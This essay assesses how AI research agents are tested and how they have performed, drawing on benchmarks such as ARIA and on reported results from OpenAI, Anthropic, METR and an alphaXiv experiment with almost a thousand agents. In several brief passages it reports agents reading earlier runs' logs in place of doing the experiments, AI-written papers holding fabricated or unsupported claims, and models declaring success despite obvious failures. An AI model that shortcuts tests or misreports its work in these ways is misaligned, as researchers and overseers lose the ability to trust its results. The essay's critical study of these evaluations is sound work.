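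GPT-5.5's chemistry result counts strongly against the view that language models can only repeat what they have read, because ordinary chemical knowledge would have misled it. It is weaker evidence that a model can invent a new kind of concept, because a false law of chemistry may still be a new combination of familiar ideas. ARIA leaves open whether models can go further. It also raises the concern that such worlds may unintentionally suit AI models if AI models help to design them.

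The scoring is generous too. ARIA counts only the best of three runs, so a system that finds every rule in 30% of its runs would get full marks about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). False rules carry no penalty, so a system could in principle improve its score by submitting a long list of guesses. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, a longer account of the test, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) acknowledge that a model that finds three rules and invents two may score the same as one that finds three and invents none. In a laboratory, the second would be a much better colleague, because nobody would waste months on invented rules.

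In ARIA's early runs, the agents could see logs from previous attempts, and some tried to read these instead of discovering the rules by experiment. Rowstron and Chadha do not regard this as cheating, since old logs are relevant evidence. But it spoiled the test by letting one run benefit from another's discoveries, so ARIA isolated the runs. In a real laboratory, reading a predecessor's notebook is sensible as long as the researcher does not present its contents as a new finding. ARIA's test does not measure whether a system would misrepresent old findings in this way.

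### A Nobel-quality discovery

Other proposed tests demand much more. The systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims by 2050 to develop AI systems that can automate Nobel-quality discoveries. King thinks progress is ahead of schedule.

Success would show that a machine's work can be important, but "automate" is an essential part of the goal. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won their share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, but people chose its problem, training data and measure of success. A tool at King's Level 1 can therefore contribute to a prize-winning discovery. To credit the machine with more than that, judges would need to know who chose the question, who discarded the failed attempts and who recognised the result.

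A test based on discoveries would also have to allow for luck. In 1928 Alexander Fleming found that mould had killed the bacteria on one of his dishes, which led to penicillin. The mould got there by luck, but Fleming had to recognise that it mattered. If a company runs ten thousand AI projects and publicises the one that succeeds, the company may have done the recognising. Several major discoveries by one system, on problems that it announced in advance, would be much better evidence of its ability.

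Failure would prove very little, as with the Nobel-calibre discoveries on Marcus's list, because nearly all people would fail too. The importance of a discovery may also take decades to become clear, too late to help a laboratory decide what to use next year.

### Rediscovering general relativity

Hassabis has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to a certain date, then testing whether it could reach a later theory such as general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

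The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the cut-off date. With a cut-off at the end of 1911, the training data would include special relativity and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Moving the cut-off to 1904 would remove both, so the system would have to work out much more itself.

Later knowledge could also leak into the training data. A nineteenth-century paper may survive in a 1950s edition with modern footnotes, and some scanned documents have the wrong date. Testers could look for leaks by asking about other later events. If the system can name the winner of the First World War, the data are contaminated. The testers' own knowledge is harder to keep out. Prompting the system to consider whether space is curved gives away much of the answer.

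Repeated attempts make luck a problem here as well. If a system has one chance in a thousand of writing down the right theory, it has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a thousand attempts. Testers who know the answer can pick it out, but a scientist in 1911 could not. The system should therefore have to submit one theory and defend it with evidence available at the time. Astronomers already knew, for example, that Mercury's orbit turns slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, and general relativity accounts for the difference.

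Passing a well-run version of the test would be very strong evidence that a machine can get from existing knowledge to a deep new theory. It would not show that the machine could run an experiment, or that it would have chosen to work on gravity if nobody had suggested it. Failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on, and the system might fail for lack of data.

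A test with many smaller discoveries would be more relevant to a colleague and less sensitive to luck. Ding and colleagues describe BioDisco, a biomedical system whose makers compare its hypotheses with literature published after a cut-off date. Ding and colleagues consider this the strongest kind of check on hypotheses used for systems of that type. Testers could also give the system a mix of ideas that later succeeded and ideas that failed, and ask it which were worth pursuing. This would test its judgement more directly.

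### General intelligence, or generality within a field?

| Criterion or test | Quality it tests |
|---|---|
| King's levels | Autonomy: how little people intervene |
| Ding and colleagues' question about judgement | Whether the system or a person decides what is new and sound |
| Qi's co-author criterion | Usefulness to a real project |
| Zheng and colleagues' conditions for approval | Whether a person can responsibly answer for a decision |
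| ASI-Bench | Finding and carrying out a method for a given question |
| ARIA's invented worlds | Discovering rules by experiment instead of recall |
| Nobel Turing Challenge | Importance of discoveries, and autonomy in making them |
| Hassabis's test | Reaching a new theory from older knowledge |

A system could meet most of these criteria within a single field. King argues that science suits AI partly because scientific problems are limited in scope, so a system mainly needs to understand the scientific context of the problem it is working on. His group's robot scientist, Adam, made new discoveries about yeast by forming hypotheses and testing them with laboratory robots, though it could do nothing else.

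Adam is a good argument against requiring general intelligence for discovery, but it was too narrow to be much of a colleague. Research raises problems that a designer did not foresee. When a result contradicts a prediction, the cause may be a wrong hypothesis, but it may also be a contaminated sample, a failing instrument or a mistake in the analysis. Finding it may require knowing, for example, that a supplier has changed the plastic in its tubes. Useful ideas can also come from outside the field. In 1986, as King recounts, Don Swanson connected separate bodies of research on fish oil and on Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, although no publication had directly linked the two.

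How much breadth a colleague needs also depends on how easily others can check its work. *AutoResearch AI* finds high autonomy more credible where a computer can run the work and quickly verify the results than where experiments are physical or slow. In mathematics, a system that knows nothing outside its specialty can still be a valuable colleague if a proof checker catches its errors. In a clinical trial, where a mistake may go unnoticed for years and harm patients, a system would need a much wider understanding of what could go wrong.

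A research colleague therefore has to be general within its field, which means coping with problems nobody listed in advance and recognising when a problem calls for someone else's knowledge. It does not need the full range of abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues require of an AGI, because the rest of the team can supply what it lacks. A machine could therefore become an excellent colleague in one branch of chemistry without being an AGI. A system meant to work without a team, like Bennett's "artificial scientist", would need more breadth.

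## How AI systems have performed in actual research

AI companies use their own systems in research and publish figures on how well they perform. Outside researchers have run AI agents through whole projects, from a question to a finished paper, and asked people or other AI models to judge the papers. Nearly all of this research is in machine learning or mathematics, where a computer can do most of the work. It is therefore a poor guide to how the same systems would perform in a chemistry laboratory or a clinical trial.

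### OpenAI's "research intern"

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 6 September that it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

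OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition, collected the data and judged the result, and it also sells AI agents. But the claim is fairly modest, because an intern in this sense needs someone else to find a problem and turn it into a well-defined task, which is often the hardest part of research.

In November the company published a second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". By October, agents working without help succeeded on an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, twice the rate in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These tasks are too short to directly test the part of the definition about tasks of a few days.

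For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report also involved at least one human intervention, so a success did not mean that the agent had worked alone. The November figures are for work that agents completed on their own and, according to Naam, rest on an updated method, so they can't simply be combined with the September figures.

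Success rates vary widely with the kind of work. The November report gives rates for monitoring training runs, launching them, and writing code for inference (running a finished model for its users). The other rates come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

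| Kind of task | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference | 25% |

Some of these categories are broader than others, and they may overlap. The results may also vary partly because success means different things in different categories. An answer to a technical question succeeds if it helps the person who asked, whereas code for inference has to work inside a large existing system. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so some of these "research tasks" are probably routine engineering.

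OpenAI's staff find the agents useful. In October the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at public prices. When the company asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) adds that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But these are hypothetical choices by employees of the company that makes the agents. A team might also prefer many fast assistants to one engineer without wanting any of the assistants to run the project.

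### How much of Anthropic's research Claude "leads"

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. According to Infobae, Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously.

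The word "leads" is therefore easy to misread. Someone who leads a project usually has a large say in its purpose, but here the person who writes the instruction may still decide that. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to produce the ratings.

METR, which devised the time-horizon measure, has since spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing the company's staff. It found that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's overall estimate is that the pace of progress roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that share applies to the increase from 1 to 1.9, Anthropic would have reached only about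 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Even if the twelvefold gain is accurate for individuals, the company's gain could be much smaller. Suppose AI makes half the work in a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24 = 13/24 of the original time, almost all of it spent on the unchanged half, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

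METR's own figure has weaknesses too. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, but leave open how much came from AI.

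Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admits that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the report came out.

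Claude is still not an independent researcher. METR found that Anthropic's staff use the models mainly as assistants. According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### Almost a thousand agents on alphaXiv

A much larger experiment, which gave agents more freedom, ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, an open platform for discussing preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed). Times Higher Education reports 936 agents. An article on the Russian site iXBT, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом*, reports almost 1,000, from 35 laboratories. Both report 936 studies, and each agent typically led one, so the accounts are compatible.

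People chose the broad themes, supplied the computing power and set the budgets. Within those limits, the agents chose hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and wrote the papers. Many of the papers were about language models or how agents do science. The agents also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms, where they criticised one another's plans and shared code.

The study has more than 40 authors, from Stanford, MIT and other institutions. They had two AI models score 202 of the agents' papers alongside comparable recent preprints by people, without revealing which were which. The scores are out of 10:

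| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Fit between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |
| Share of papers with a new method, concept or problem setting | 20% | 89% |

The agents' lead on rigour is limited evidence that their research was more rigorous, because the ratings are based on the text of the papers. The same study found that reviewers who ran the code and data caught flaws that AI reviewers missed when they saw only the text. A paper can describe a careful control experiment that its code never carried out. A high score therefore shows that a paper describes sound methods, which is weaker evidence than a successful rerun. The human preprints may have similar hidden faults, and the scores don't indicate which group had more.

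People score higher than the agents on novelty by both measures, but the gap in ratings is only 0.4 points, while the share of papers with something new is more than four times as high for people (89% against 20%). One possible reason is that a small variation on an existing test can raise a novelty rating without counting as new in a yes-or-no judgment. The 89% also suggests that the standard was generous, because few scientists would say that nine in ten preprints introduce something new. If so, the agents' 20% is a poor result.

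Some of the agents' conduct would reflect well on human researchers. They routinely corrected their own preliminary claims in public and acknowledged negative results as often as positive ones. According to the study, they also found substantial errors in human-written papers. In the final week, one laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers.

### What human referees said

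The alphaXiv scores came from AI judges, which may overlook faults that people who know a field would see. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which found agents better at engineering than at judgement, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The human answers were not yet public, so the agents should not have been able to look them up. Buntz (2026) reports a budget of $3,000 in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The researchers who did the original work rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

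Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. Researchers who have spent months on a question may also judge someone else's different answer harshly, but they are well placed to notice what it missed. The task was also closer to real research than most tests of this kind, in which an agent only has to raise its score on a fixed metric.

The AI Scientist, made by the Japanese company Sakana AI and its collaborators, has the best-known success with human reviewers. In 2025, with the organisers' agreement, the team submitted three machine-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. Nature published the team's own paper about the system in March 2026, after a much harder review than the workshop's.

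This was a real achievement for a program that had produced the idea, the code and the text. But workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than main conferences, and people had picked the three papers from a larger set. The program could sometimes write an acceptable workshop paper, but the result doesn't show whether it could tell which of its papers was acceptable.

*ScientistTwo* (2026) makes a bolder claim for a newer system, describing it as an expert-level research agent whose manuscripts meet the standard of top conferences. The manuscripts' scores appear to come from an automated reviewer. The paper also treats it as a sign of analytical rigour that one of the system's manuscripts has 9 figures and 12 tables, compared with 4 figures and 2 tables from an earlier system. This is weak evidence, because a machine can easily produce more figures.

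Automated review can also accept flawed papers. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which automated review accepted only ten of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems. Human reviewers still found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted papers.

### Results in mathematics

Mathematics avoids part of this difficulty, because a computer can often check a result however strange the method behind it. The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12, but in eleven dimensions nobody knows the exact value. By May 2026, AI agents working on a shared public platform had raised the best known lower bound from 593 to 604 through a series of submissions in which they borrowed one another's ideas. To check the new bound, a computer only has to confirm that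 all 604 outer spheres touch the central one and that none of the 182,106 pairs overlaps.

Long proofs, such as the one OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, are harder to check. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports the company's claim that the proof solves a Millennium Prize Problem that has been open for about 90 years. The problem essentially asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can ever develop a point where the equations break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. It therefore cannot award the prize for this proof before late 2028.

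In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind that proof, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. Even when a Lean proof is valid, people still have to check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, a correct proof about two-dimensional flow would not solve the prize problem, because mathematicians settled that case decades ago.

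Checking 722 manuscripts by hand would take one referee about 28 years, at two weeks each. The referee would also have to decide which results other mathematicians could use, and a proof checker does not help with that.

If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, it will be far stronger evidence of research ability than an accepted workshop paper. It will still be little evidence of an ability to choose problems, because people had stated this one precisely and agreed on its importance long before any language model existed.

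### From choosing a problem to judging the result

AI systems have done best at work that somebody has already specified, but even there their results get worse as the work gets longer. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that, on AI research tasks, agents from around 2025 beat human experts under short time limits and lost to them under long ones. On a test of replicating machine-learning papers from scratch, the best agent of early 2025 scored 27% and people scored 41% on the same subset of papers. These models are old, and the survey found no later results for either test. OpenAI's figures for much newer systems show the same decline with length but include no human comparison.

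AI systems are weaker at choosing the problem. Pre-training staff, who work on the first and largest phase of a model's training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Staff in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. These accounts rely on people's memories of who thought of what, which is often unclear even between two human colleagues.

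OpenAI's September report also found that very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an important decision stated in one sentence may take thousands of lines of code to carry out.

AI agents can choose research questions when someone asks them to. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent formed its own questions and produced five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and rated their novelty and generality low. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do.

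The evidence on how well AI agents check research is mixed. The agents on alphaXiv retracted mistakes and caught faults by rerunning experiments, but they did not do this reliably, and according to the study, discussion among agents was not enough to ensure rigour. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, which describes four autonomous projects, three of which failed, reports that the models tended to declare success despite obvious failures. Those projects used models from 2025, but according to TechRadar, seemingly finished work by OpenAI's agents can still contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

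Outside the companies, much of the work of checking papers falls on referees. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026) reports that submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026. Machine-written papers are only one possible reason for the increase, but a machine that writes papers faster than anyone can check them adds to the referees' workload. The paper argues for systems whose decisions human scientists can inspect, with people re-examining disputed or inconclusive results.

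Of the tasks in research, judging which results are important has changed least. After the alphaXiv experiment, people had to go through the agents' papers to work out which findings deserved attention. At OpenAI, people decide which ideas and results to pursue. A system that produced 936 studies would save researchers far more time if it could also identify the five worth reading.

### What may come from the setup

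AI systems depend on people partly because people don't allow them to make certain decisions. OpenAI's staff decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and the company would presumably want that even if a model could make those decisions well.

Limited budgets may explain part of the novelty gap on alphaXiv. Without human direction, the agents mostly worked on small, freely available models and minor variants of existing benchmarks. A student with little money might do the same, since small models are cheap to run and existing benchmarks don't have to be built. A fair comparison would be with people who had the same budgets and twelve weeks, not with ordinary preprints.

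The instructions given to an AI system also affect its research. During development, the system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* produced different kinds of research depending on the one or two sentences that set the research area and on the procedure for forming a question. Its low novelty scores may therefore partly reflect a poor procedure, which could be improved without changing the model. The way the system was organised may also contribute, since *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that teams of agents did worse than their best member.

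The setup is unlikely to explain everything. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Even then, agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The comparable figure at Google, whose chart covers a single period, is about nine minutes.

People supplied most of the central ideas at OpenAI. A shortage of money cannot be the main reason, because the heaviest users' agents cost $23,000 a day at public prices. But researchers there mostly ask agents to carry out tasks, and an agent given a finished plan has little opportunity to contribute an idea. The pre-training staff who credited Codex with some of the insights were the ones who had talked their ideas through with it.
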